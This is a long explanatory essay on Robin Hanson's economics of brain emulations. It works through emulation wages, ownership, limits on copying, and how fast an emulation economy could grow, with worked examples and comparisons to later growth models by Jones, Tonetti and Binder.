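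Suppose a second emulated lawyer, equally able, would keep making copies until income per copy fell to $5,000, and a third until it fell to $2,200, barely more than her running costs. After the first lawyer stops at $20,000, the second continues, and then the third. The first lawyer's refusal only changes whose copies do the work. In the end there are more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them are copies of one person, and many of those who used to do the work have lost their jobs.

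The lawyers already running might push the wage down even further, because a copy may work for less than the income that would persuade someone to create it. A copy of the first lawyer who expected $20,000 and still owes money on her hardware may well accept $5,000 rather than stop running.

In a footnote, Hanson defines "a few" as enough willing emulations that they can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high. He is more cautious in *The Age of Em*, where he expects almost all wages to be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities by the time 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and there are 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. If an emulation cost $2,000 to run, its wage could then be as high as about $8,000. That would be a tiny income for a human lawyer, but the emulation would have three-quarters of it left after paying its running costs.

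High wages also wouldn't last in trades where no emulation had experience. If accountants earned enough to cover the cost of training, lenders would finance copies of the lawyer who planned to retrain as accountants. Hanson expects this to take longer, because people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. An emulation could read the textbooks at high speed, but at first most of her colleagues would be humans working at human speed.

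### The formula and a worked example

Hanson later gave a formula for the wage in an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. Written as an equation, it is:

wage = hardware and running cost + (training cost ÷ number of trained copies) + premium for competition

The premium is the extra pay needed to get two productive emulations to compete for the same type of job. With only one supplier, clients would have to pay what she asked. All three costs must cover the same amount of work, so the example below uses one subjective year.

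Hardware and running costs are $2,000, as before. Training a specialist in shipping contracts costs $300,000 and lasts a ten-year career, so the copies together have to recover $30,000 a year, ignoring interest. The premium is $200, about what the least demanding lawyer wants beyond her running costs. All these figures are invented.

| Trained copies | Training cost per copy | Annual wage |
|---|---:|---:|
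| 1 | $30,000 | $32,200 |
| 10 | $3,000 | $5,200 |
| 100 | $300 | $2,500 |
| 1,000 | $30 | $2,230 |

Suppose a human lawyer needs at least $15,000 a year for food, housing and medicine. At the wage for 1,000 copies, a year's work would cover less than eight weeks of these expenses. Moving into a tiny specialism wouldn't help, because she would need $45,000 a year to live and recover the cost of the same training, while an emulation with no copies would need only $32,200.

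The result depends on cheap hardware. If hardware cost $30,000 a year instead of $2,000, the human could undercut the emulation. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson says the turning point comes when renting an emulation costs substantially less than a human subsistence wage. He expects emulations to quickly dominate the economy after that.

Wages could also fall below the figures in the table. An emulation who works eight hours and rests 16 needs hardware for the whole day. Hanson told io9 that a copy who works eight hours and then ends costs a third as much per hour of work. If enough capable emulations agreed to such short lives, the hardware cost in the example would fall to about $670 and the wage to about $900.

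### Why the wage falls whether emulations are owned or free

So far the lawyer has been free to turn down a copy. Suppose instead that the firm owns her, buys the $4,000 computer, pays for the power and sells her work. While that work sells for $150,000 a year, each copy makes a large profit, so the firm keeps copying her, and rival firms copy their own equally good lawyers. Each additional copy lowers the price of legal work, and the firms stop when another one would bring in only what it costs. Free emulations stop borrowing to buy hardware at about the same point.

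Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* applies this reasoning in a mathematical model of growth. Investors in the model shift money between ordinary computers and machines that can replace human workers until both earn the same return. They must be able to recover the cost of a machine worker from its wages, but it doesn't matter whether they own the machine or it is free and repays a debt. Hanson told the 2012 audience that most of his predictions about emulations likewise hold whether a copy starts as a slave, with a gift of resources, or with a loan.

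The two cases match only if owners compete. A firm that owned every emulated contract lawyer would make more money by running fewer of them and charging more. They also match only if some free emulations ask for very little. A free lawyer might insist on long holidays that do nothing for her work, while an owner would give a lawyer only the rest that made her more productive. Wages for free emulations would therefore exceed owners' costs by the cost of whatever extras the least demanding capable emulation insists on. Hanson thinks this gap would be small, because he expects copying to favour people who insist on little.

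### What an owner gains

Slavery brings little profit when wages are close to costs, and Overcoming Bias' *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* supports this with the economist Paul Krugman's account of serfdom. Krugman wrote that by 1300 Europe was so crowded that serfdom had withered away. Russian serfdom arose mainly in the sixteenth century, when gunpowder made the steppes safe to settle. Land became plentiful and labour scarce, so landowners bound peasants to the land to stop them bargaining for more.

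Hanson considers emulations who cost $10 a year to create when the market wage is $100. The $90 difference would tempt people to keep hidden slaves. He concludes that the most robust protection against slavery is to let wages fall to near subsistence. But every free emulation would then lose the $90 too. This protection is more appealing if hidden computers are hard to find.

The argument is also much weaker for the early years. When the first emulated lawyer starts work, clients still pay $150,000 a year, and an owner would make about $148,000 of that from each copy. Ownership would be most profitable when lawmakers were deciding whether to allow it.

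Caplan's method of testing copies and then threatening them, described at Econlib, could raise profits for a while. If fear made each lawyer produce 10% more, her owner would gain about $220 a year in the example. But other owners could use the same method, and competition would then pass most of the gain to clients. To keep earning more than their costs, owners would need something their rivals couldn't copy, such as the only saved state of an exceptional lawyer.

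### Copy families that hold up their price

Copies don't have to compete with one another. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some copy families would decide centrally how many copies to make, and sell their labour for well above the cost of running one more copy. Software companies already price this way, because they have to recover the cost of writing a program that costs almost nothing to duplicate. If each copy of the shipping lawyer could sell her services for the cost of her hardware, nobody would recover the $300,000 spent on training her.

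A reader of Overcoming Bias thought such arrangements would collapse. Processing time would go to the highest bidder, and a copy facing deletion would give up all her earnings to keep running. A single copy willing to undercut the family would push the wage down to the cost of computing. Hanson replied that the family pays for a copy's training and marketing in return for a share of her wages. A copy who owes that share can't agree to work for bare subsistence. Families without such contracts would not cover their costs and would go bankrupt.

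The reader objected that contracts don't enforce themselves, and asked why a copy would keep a promise to die rather than accept low pay. She might lose nothing by breaking it, but she would need someone to run her and someone to hire her. An honest operator could refuse to run a copy without her family's permission, and a client with confidential business may not want a lawyer who has just broken a contract. Some copies would find dishonest operators, just as some people use pirated software, and families would lose part of their income. Even imperfect enforcement could be enough to recover training costs, especially when each copy owes only $30 a year.

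Charging much more than that would be harder because other families can train lawyers too. If one family asked for $10,000 and another offered nearly the same work for $2,230, clients would switch.

### Scarce talent

Today, the best lawyer in a field can serve only a few clients, so the tenth best also earns well. When anyone can hire a copy of the best lawyer, her talent is no longer scarce. *The Age of Em*, in a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, predicts that most of the extra pay for being smarter, healthier or prettier would disappear, though pay would still cover training costs. Employers would also hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

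The best family could still charge for its lead over the next best. Overcoming Bias' *Boost For Being Best* estimates this lead for the best of 10 billion people. If talent follows a bell curve, the best person is on average about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.147 above the runner-up. Using the spread of wages today, Hanson calculates that the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person, just over 3% more productive than the second best, and 5% more than the third.

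In the worked example, a 3% lead is worth about $70 a year. Hanson converts this into leisure and finds that the best emulation could take about 20 extra minutes off each day. If the two best families stopped competing with each other but still competed with the third, the best could take 30 extra minutes and the second best ten. He thinks these figures are too low, partly because many real talents have more extreme outliers than a bell curve does. The five richest people in the world, for example, have each been about 10% richer than the next, and a lead that size would allow about an hour off. When a reader pointed out that the family might spend the surplus on something other than its workers' leisure, Hanson agreed and said he had only calculated what families could afford.

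Some emulations, which Hanson called "open source" in his 2012 talk, might push prices down by letting anyone copy them. They would do almost any job for anyone who paid for their hardware, so other emulations could charge extra only for being better. If an open-source lawyer costs $2,000 a year, a lawyer who gets 10% more done can't charge much more than $2,200.

### Jobs that need a human

Physical work would protect some humans for a time. Hanson wrote in 1994 that janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers', because the first emulations would lack ordinary bodies. He doesn't expect this protection to last, and by 2012 he was guessing that emulations would do about a fifth of their work in physical bodies of various kinds.

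Demand for work done by humans could protect human workers for longer. In a passage from *Superintelligence* reproduced on the website Afflictor, Bostrom suggests that people might prefer human athletes, artists, lovers and leaders even when machines are as good or better. A concert audience may want to know that the pianist is experiencing the music. But he compares human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. He thinks horses survive mainly because people enjoy riding and racing them.

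The economist Tyler Cowen is more hopeful. *Superintelligence 17*, another instalment of the online reading group, quotes his view that smart machines will always complement people. After hearing a doctor describe her work, he thought she sounded more like a therapist, friend and motivational coach, and he didn't expect machines to replace her in that role. He expects people who work well with machines to become very rich and to hire others for personal services.

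In Hanson's growth model, human wages rise along with the world economy if customers always spend a fixed share of world income on services that only humans can provide. For example, if human labour's share of output falls from 25% to 5% while output grows from 100 to 1,000, total human wages double from 25 to 50.

An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience an hour's dinner with a human waiter as nearly six weeks. Most of the demand for human company would therefore have to come from humans and from emulations running at close to human speed, and the share of world income they spend might shrink. Human wages in jobs that provide this company would depend partly on whether humans kept enough property to buy these services from each other.

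### Wage floors

A government could set a minimum wage for emulations. It would have to apply to subjective hours, or an employer could speed up a worker a thousandfold and pay her one hour's wage for a thousand hours of work.

In 2006 Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued about whether minimum-wage laws for emulations could work. Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson answered with the example of John Smith, an emulation whose new business needs 10,000 workers. Hardware for each worker costs $1 a year, but the legal minimum wage is $100. Obeying the law would cost Smith $1 million a year, while secretly using copies of himself would cost $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies probably wouldn't complain. To stop him, inspectors would have to check every computer that could run an emulation fairly efficiently, or estimate how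 many workers it took to make any given product.

Hanson added that governments would have to prevent "free wage zones", and that this would require global governance. Hughes agreed, but he didn't think evasion was a reason to give up on labour law. Employers evade minimum wages today, and his answer is better state enforcement. Police can't catch most speeding drivers from the roadside, for example, but they could with a tracker in every car. He also proposed laws limiting work to 50 hours a week, or reserving at least 30% of an emulation's processing time for its own unpaid enrichment.

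Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising emulations' wages to more than ten times their unregulated level, say from $1 a year to $10. He concluded that wages would be very low by today's standards whatever governments did. They would be low in dollars, but an emulation who earned ten times her running costs could support herself by working one day in ten, or save most of her pay. If Hanson is right about what regulation could achieve, a wage floor could help emulations a great deal but would do little for the humans who compete with them.

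### Limits on copying

Higher pay would also mean fewer emulations, because clients would buy less of their work. Hanson said in the debate that wages could stay far above the cost of creating emulations only if something prevented the vast majority of them from existing. Hughes accepted that regulation would reduce copying and was happy to limit it directly, since he believes that only existing people have rights. Hanson thinks it is good to create someone whose life is worth living, so he counts the missing emulations as a loss, though not necessarily a decisive one. People who agree on the wage formula can therefore still disagree about whether to limit copying.

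A cap on the number of copies could keep an emulation's pay high, but a tax on copies would not. With a tax of $5,000 a year on each copy, clients in the example would pay $7,230 for a lawyer's work, but she would still keep only $2,230, because funders would go on making copies until her pay after tax just covered costs. Under a cap, if funders held the permits, they could choose whichever lawyer agreed to hand over the largest share of her wages, and she might end up no better off. Emulations would benefit reliably only if they held the permits themselves.

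In 1994, Hanson preferred taxes to bans, with the proceeds going to people who would otherwise lose out. Both would be open to the kind of cheating that tempted John Smith. *The Age of Em* says that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but that this would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

### Refusing to copy

Most capable people might refuse to create copies who would live at subsistence. Hanson agreed in 1994 that few people who would make productive emulations would work for so little, but he expected lenders to look for the exceptions. A copy who needs $20,000 a year to find life worth living is a bad credit risk if wages in its trade will soon fall to $5,000. Lenders would do better with the few capable people whose values are most extreme and pliable, because they are the most likely to keep repaying.

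Each loan creates another lawyer with the same attitude, who can take out her own loan. If every lawyer makes one copy in each round, a single lawyer becomes more than a million after 20 rounds. Lenders would need some protection against default. Hanson suggests that they could refuse anyone whose copies had deliberately defaulted before, or lend to the copy family as a whole.

Over many rounds of copying, he expects the most successful families to be those that earn the best long-term return on their investments, including investments in leisure. Pleasures that didn't earn back what they cost would disappear, but the process wouldn't favour poverty for its own sake. A lawyer who gave up sleep and drafted worse contracts would lose out to one who rested. A family that made copies just because it liked having them would grow quickly, but would later lose both wealth and numbers.

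Refusing to work for low pay could hold wages up for longer if there were very few emulations. Three emulated lawyers could agree not to work for less than $50,000, and the agreement might last as long as scanning a fourth cost too much. But the high wage would give investors a reason to pay for that scan. As scanning became cheaper, the agreement would have to include every capable person who might undercut it, including people who had not yet been scanned. That seems very unlikely without the force of law.

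### Pay, total income and human wages

Emulations can earn a lot in total even if each is paid little, provided enough of them are employed. Suppose 10,000 human contract lawyers used to earn $150,000 each, or $1.5 billion together. If cheap legal work leads clients to employ a million emulated lawyers at $2,230 each, the total rises to $2.23 billion. If they employ only 300,000, it falls to about $670 million.

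Hanson expects total wages to rise even as each emulation's wage falls. When an audience member asked in 2012 how wages could fall while the economy grew quickly, he answered that the number of emulations would grow much faster than their wages fell. *The Age of Em* predicts that wages would make up a larger share of world income. In his 1994 essay, Hanson noted that employers with very cheap workers would use more of them and fewer computers and other productivity aids.

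Human wages would fall to about the cost of running an emulation in jobs that emulations can do, and would keep falling as computers got cheaper. They could rise in jobs that only humans can do. Human income could rise even if human wages disappeared, since people also own property. Caplan reported at Econlib that he and Hanson agreed that humans would consume well above subsistence, while intelligent machines, which would vastly outnumber them, would earn only their subsistence.

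These differences make it hard to say who is poor. Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him which poor he meant. If a lawyer has a million copies who each earn $2,230 a year, they are among the poorest people in the world when counted individually, but as one family they earn more than $2 billion a year.

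## How fast emulations could outgrow and outpace humans

A copy family can grow only as fast as somebody builds computers for its members to run on. How quickly those computers could be built, and how large the economy would become, depends mainly on copying. Emulations can also run faster than humans, which gets a single piece of work done sooner, but discussions often confuse this with copying, which gets more work done at once.

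### Copying

Human populations grow slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes 15 years or so to mature, not counting professional training. Hanson's growth model uses a human growth rate of 1.5% a year, at which a population doubles in 46 years. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) points out that a copy of an upload needs no time to mature, and suggests that a population of uploads could double in days or less.

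If the number of copies of an emulated lawyer doubled every day, one lawyer would become more than eight billion, roughly the present human population, in 33 days. But she could keep multiplying only while suitable hardware was idle. If a cloud company had a million empty machines, her copies could fill them in 20 days and would then have to wait for more to be built. Shulman and Bostrom therefore tie the growth of digital minds to hardware, which they expect manufacturers to build quickly as long as the minds' work pays for it.

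Bostrom himself concludes that the economy couldn't keep up with freely copying uploads, and that a shortage of resources would soon limit their growth. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would not help for long, because the resources within reach would grow roughly with the square of time, while copying multiplies the population by a fixed factor in each period. "Days or less" is therefore a reasonable figure for filling empty computers, but over several years the population can grow only as fast as people add computing power and the energy to run it.

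Copying also lets an employer replace a workforce quickly. Shulman and Bostrom note that an operator can delete a digital mind and immediately replace it with the newest version. If Parliament rewrote company law, the firm could teach the new rules to one copy of the lawyer and replace the other thousand with copies of her that afternoon.

### What a faster emulation costs

*Fast Em Bosses*, from Overcoming Bias, explains why the cost of running an emulation rises roughly in proportion to its speed. A brain has a very large number of cells working at the same time, and their signals change far more slowly than those in an electronic circuit. One processor can therefore simulate many cells in turn and still keep up with a living brain. To double the speed, an operator could give each processor half as many cells and use twice as many processors, at about twice the cost.

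Above about a million times human speed, running an emulation 1% faster costs more than 1% extra. At some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed, spending more cannot make it any faster.

The cost of memory limits how slowly emulations would run. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that halving an emulation's speed halves the computing it needs, but not the storage for the contents of its brain. Once storage makes up most of the cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. Hanson used Grace's figures for the brain to estimate that the slowest emulations would run at about one ten-billionth of human speed, give or take a factor of 10,000. An emulation running at one ten-billionth of human speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year.

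A law firm with 1,000 computers can therefore run 1,000 lawyers at human speed or one lawyer at 1,000 times human speed. Either way, it gets 1,000 hours of legal work per hour. The choice hardly matters if the firm has 1,000 unrelated contracts. But if it has one merger agreement that needs 40 hours of thought, and every clause depends on the others, 1,000 lawyers would mostly get in each other's way, while a single fast one would finish in under two and a half minutes.

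This is why Hanson calls it a myth that faster minds mean much faster economic growth. Growth depends on how much work the economy can do, and the same money buys about the same amount of work at any speed in the proportional range.

### When speed is worth paying for

Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that emulations would run at roughly 1,000 times human speed. He expects them to pay for speed when they are racing a competitor, when a project would otherwise take a large part of the economy's doubling time, and when they want to out-think someone in a negotiation. Speed also helps when it matters that different tasks fit together. One very fast emulation could write every part of a large program, or fill the top thousand management jobs in a company, without needing meetings to coordinate the work. An emulation that worked at human speed could also sleep at 1,000 times that speed and return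 to work in half a minute.

In many jobs, the extra speed is wasted. If a human client takes one minute to answer a question, an emulated lawyer running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a wait of nearly 17 hours. She could pause or move to slower hardware for the call. Hanson expects emulations who often talk to humans to run at close to human speed.

Robot bodies would also seem slow to a fast emulation. If she ran at 1,000 times human speed, a robot arm that takes one second to lift a box would seem to her to take almost 17 minutes. Hanson expects an emulation that manages a physical system to run just fast enough to respond to the system's quickest natural movements. Small bodies move faster than large ones, and he calculates that a body that felt natural at a speed-up of 1,000 would be about a millimetre tall. A body that small might be useful for repairing tiny machinery, but not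 for moving heavy goods.

Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, says an emulation with three years to work on a problem will always beat a human who has one day. This is true of problems that need only thought. If the answer depends on a bacterial culture that takes a night to grow, both will have one result in the morning, though the emulation will have planned the experiment better.

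Distance also matters, because light travels at about 300,000 kilometres a second. A signal takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back. To an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human, that delay would feel like a tenth of a second, which is about as fast as a human can react. This fits Hanson's estimate that emulations at this speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Between London and New York, a reply would take at least 37 subjective seconds, so two lawyers running at this speed would probably write to each other instead of talking. At a speed-up of a million, the limit for comfortable meetings would fall from 15 kilometres to 15 metres.

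### Hanson's growth model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson worked out how much growth would speed up if investors could manufacture workers. The model counts labour as an amount of work, so one emulation at double speed is the same as two at ordinary speed. It applies equally to emulations and to any other machine that can do human jobs. Its main equation is:

Y = A × Lᵅ × Kᵝ × Mᵞ

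The symbols and Hanson's example values are:

- **Y** is the economy's output per year.
- **A** is general technology, or how much output the economy gets from given inputs. It improves by 1% a year.
- **L** is labour, the sum of human labour (H) and the labour of machines that can replace humans (U). The human population grows by 1.5% a year.
- **K** is all capital other than computers, such as factories, roads and training.
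- **M** is ordinary computers, which help workers but can't replace them.
- **P**, which enters through investors' decisions, is the price of computers. It halves every two years, a continuous fall of about 34.7% a year.
- **α, β and γ** give the percentage by which output rises when labour, other capital or computers rise by 1%. Hanson sets them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02.

The last three values add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose these diminishing returns to keep the estimate cautious.

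The growth rate follows in five steps.

1. Output grows by the growth of technology, plus 0.25 times the growth of labour, 0.5 times the growth of other capital, and 0.02 times the growth of computers.
2. Investors add factories and roads until another one would earn only the normal rate of interest. If that rate stays constant, other capital grows exactly as fast as output.
3. Investors treat computers the same way, but computers keep getting cheaper. The number of computers therefore grows as fast as output plus another 34.7% a year.
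4. While humans do all the work, labour grows by 1.5% a year. If g is the growth rate of output in percent, then g = 1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.5g + 0.02 × (g + 34.7). Solving this gives g = 4.3% a year, or a doubling time of 16 years.
5. Once emulations do nearly all the work, labour is something that investors buy in the form of computers, so it grows as fast as computers do. Now g = 1 + 0.5g + 0.27 × (g + 34.7). Solving this gives g = 45% a year, or a doubling time of 18 months.

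Growth becomes ten times faster for two reasons. First, falling computer prices now affect inputs with a weight of 0.27, up from 0.02, which makes the outside push on growth five times larger. Second, reinvestment roughly doubles the effect of any outside push. A growing economy used to soon have more machines than people to run them, but now it can build the people too, so each round of growth adds more to the next.

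If demand for human service keeps the weight of human labour at 0.05, the same calculation gives growth of 31% a year, or a doubling time of 27 months.

The result is sensitive to the starting values. Raising all three weights by 20%, and lowering technological progress so that growth before emulations stays the same, cuts the new doubling time from 18 months to less than six. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production. There, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate. A model this sensitive to the third decimal place can't give a reliable forecast, and Hanson sensibly based his main result on the version without this learning effect.

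He calls the 18-month figure conservative, and in most respects it is. But the model assumes that new capital is ready the moment somebody orders it and never wears out. Both assumptions make the modeled growth too fast.

The change could be more gradual. In another version of the model, humans have a larger advantage over computers in some jobs than in others, and computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. Suppose jobs are ranked by the human advantage, and it is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per human grew by 22% a year, computers would go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in about four years.

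### Why wages fall with computer prices

Because emulated workers in Hanson's model earn the same return as other computers, their wages follow computer prices. A computer's owner needs to earn enough each year to cover the interest on its price and the amount by which that price falls. With an invented interest rate of 5%, a $4,000 computer must bring in about $1,600 a year. Two years later the same computer costs $2,000 and needs to bring in only $800. Wages therefore halve every two years too. (The fuller wage formula in the previous section adds training and other costs.)

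The number of emulations grows by about 80% a year, with 45 percentage points coming from economic growth and 35 from cheaper hardware. After two years there are almost five times as many emulations, each earning half as much, so their total wages have grown about two and a half times, as has the economy. An emulation whose main expense is hardware is no worse off, because her hardware also costs half as much.

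### The one-month estimate

The Age of Em assumes that the emulation economy doubles every month, which is 18 times as fast as the growth model's main result. This figure does not come from the model, and Hanson supports it with two other arguments.

One concerns how quickly factories could reproduce themselves. In a passage quoted at Econlib, he describes 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half could be made just as fast, a printer could copy itself in a week. If that half took ten times as long, copying would take five weeks. He concludes that present manufacturing could reproduce itself in a few weeks to a few months.

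The weakness of this argument is that making printers also takes plastic, metal and electricity, so refineries, mines and power stations would have to multiply as fast as the printers do. The half of the parts that a printer can't print probably also includes the ones that are harder to make.

Hanson's other argument comes from history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found three periods of fairly steady growth, each more than 100 times as fast as the last:

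| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---:|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

If the next jump is as large as earlier ones, the new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his 2000 revision, Hanson described a doubling time measured in days, but said the history only weakly suggested it. In his later book, he estimated between a week and a month.

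These numbers depend heavily on the choice of curve. The 6.3-year doubling time is the speed that industry reaches in the fitted curve after a long transition, and the world economy has not yet come close to it. Hanson also fitted a simpler curve, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It had an extra period between farming and modern industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and so had some smaller jumps to extrapolate from. Under that curve, the next doubling time could be anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson prefers the first curve, but the data give little reason to rule out the second, and its range easily includes the 18 months from the growth model.

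The data are also poor. Hanson had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that fancy mathematics gave more insight here than an informal argument, even though they had written a mathematical paper on long-run growth.

In the growth-model paper, Hanson's median prediction from this history was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That hasn't happened. He had said the uncertainty was large, so the miss doesn't refute his method, but it is a reason to give the one-month figure little weight.

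### Two years at different speeds

The difference between 18 months and one month may sound like a matter of detail, but it becomes enormous within two years.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Size after two years |
|---|---|---:|
| 15 years | World economy in recent decades | 1.1 times |
| 27 months | Hanson's model, some jobs stay human | 1.9 times |
| 18 months | Hanson's model | 2.5 times |
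| 1 month | *The Age of Em* | 16.8 million times |

An economy that grew to two and a half times its size in two years would be the fastest-growing in history, but people would still recognise it. It would need more power stations, and there would be time to hold an election about them. An economy that grew to 16.8 million times its earlier size would have had to rebuild almost everything several times over.

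Most of the new output wouldn't be for humans. When an Econlib reader asked what emulations would produce so much of, Hanson replied that a subsistence economy mostly makes what its members need to subsist. For emulations, this means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication.

Economic growth would also seem slow to a fast emulation. At a speed-up of 1,000, one month is about 83 subjective years, so even in Hanson's fastest-growing economy, which doubles in about a month, an emulation would see only one doubling in a long career. If the economy took 18 months to double, that would be 1,500 subjective years. Fast emulations could therefore be far ahead of humans in thinking long before their economy outgrew the human one.

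### Caplan's bottlenecks

Caplan called monthly doubling the craziest claim in Hanson's book. At Econlib he wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks slow this kind of growth in the real world, and that zoning rules alone might be enough to slow it. Hanson could answer that the emulation economy will start wherever the rules are friendliest, but Caplan thinks even those places have plenty of hurdles, especially for a technology that threatens people in power. Natural resources and good locations would also run short. And if emulations turned out to be bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual pace.

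He dismissed the argument from past jumps, writing that almost all fantastic claims are false and that two flimsy arguments can't make a claim believable when its probability starts near zero. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate. By that standard, Hanson's 18 months is also much too fast.

Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias that someone could have used the same reasoning to argue that farming or industry would never speed up growth. Obstacles probably did delay both, but people eventually overcame them. He accepts that regulation would delay the emulation economy too, and says his book is about what happens afterwards. He asks whether such obstacles could last forever when a city or nation that removed them might quickly dominate the world.

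This is a good answer on zoning, because a government that sees its neighbour's economy doubling every year or two has a strong reason to change its planning laws. It is weaker on physical delays, because changing the law doesn't make ore easier to dig up. It also does little to address the crucial tasks that emulations might do badly, the part of Caplan's objection that economists have since developed furthest.

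### How much one missing task matters

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such tasks weak links. Its model covers AI and other automation in general, but the same issue applies to emulations. How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for too little of another. Hanson's equation has an elasticity of 1. With that value, an economy that can do one task without limit can produce without limit, however badly it does the rest. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so a shortage in one task limits what the whole economy can produce.

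The two models give very different results when humans keep a small part of the work. In Hanson's, leaving human labour with a weight of 0.05 lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy where machines do 95% of tasks with infinite productivity and humans must do the other 5%. Output rises to about 3.6 times its earlier level by their formula, and then grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, a rate they put at 0.5% a year. If machines can do every task, growth explodes in their model too.

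So the speed of growth depends almost entirely on whether the last few tasks can be handed over. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth won't speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

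Jones and Tonetti expect some tasks to stay human for decades, including calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. Engineers find these hard to automate because nobody can write down everything a good nurse or electrician knows, but an emulation of a good nurse or electrician already has that knowledge. If emulations are as faithful as Hanson assumes, the only remaining weak links are tasks that need a body nobody can build or that have a customer who insists on a human.

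The need for bodies could seriously limit emulations' growth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a task as a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless people do ever more of the task or an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. If even one essential physical task of this kind is impossible to automate, human workers keep a place in the economy however much computing power it has. The argument is sound, but it assumes that such a task exists, and naming one is hard. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor doubts that dexterity will be a bottleneck for long, seeing the remaining problems in robotics as fairly ordinary hardware engineering, and expects the weak links after 2030 to be mostly things like energy.

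Bayesian Investor also weakens the case for slow growth by distinguishing work that might stay human, such as dementia care and professional sport, from the work needed to build another factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise separates the growth of industry from the growth of measured output. If robots can mine the materials, make the parts and assemble more robots, industry can expand by itself even if the economy still has too few kindergarten teachers. Measured output might then grow slowly, because people would spend a growing share of their income on the few things that only humans can do. The number of emulations and power stations depends on the growth of industry rather than of measured output.

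Complementary tasks also don't guarantee slow growth if the list of human tasks keeps shrinking. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which capital and labour may be complements at any given level of automation. But more capital and data lead to more automation, which produces more capital and data, so output can still become infinite in a finite time. Real output can't become infinite, so something the model leaves out, such as materials, would have to slow growth.

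### What present factories could do

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which does account for materials, estimates how fast the economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but production methods otherwise stayed the same. Binder used US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and data on how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly it wears out. He then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system, including its mines, steelworks and power stations, could reproduce itself.

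The table gives his results for plants that run around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row adds one cost to those above it.

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free labour, all output reinvested | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Dearer mining and energy | 70% | 1.0 years |
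| Waiting for construction and delivery | 59% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 years |

These figures are close to Hanson's 18 and 27 months, although Binder used a different method. Hanson's model gets most of its growth from cheaper computers and assumes that capital appears instantly, while Binder holds technology fixed and accounts for the delays in adding capital. Their rough agreement makes a doubling time of one to two years fairly believable for an economy that can manufacture its workers.

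Emulations might do worse than Binder's AI workers. His calculation uses a middle estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain's performance, and a program that models every brain cell would probably need more. If both robots and computing cost ten times as much as he assumes, the growth rate in the second row falls from 79% to 46%, which gives a doubling time of a year and a half.

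The work also helps rank Caplan's bottlenecks by size. Binder estimates that poorer ores of copper, iron and other metals would take only about two percentage points off the growth rate. Oil matters more, since building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power at the prices expected for 2030 would leave growth at 45% to 50% a year, before accounting for construction delays. The tables don't cover location or planning rules. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, a podcast interview with Fin Moorhouse, Binder sides with Hanson on these and argues that competition makes restraint unstable. If one of two equal countries reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years.

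Monthly doubling looks much less plausible. Binder's hypothetical economy takes six months to double even with free labour, no maintenance stops and no consumption. He cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build, as an example of best current practice in construction. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 45-fold while such a factory was being built. It would also need to replace oil after about two months.

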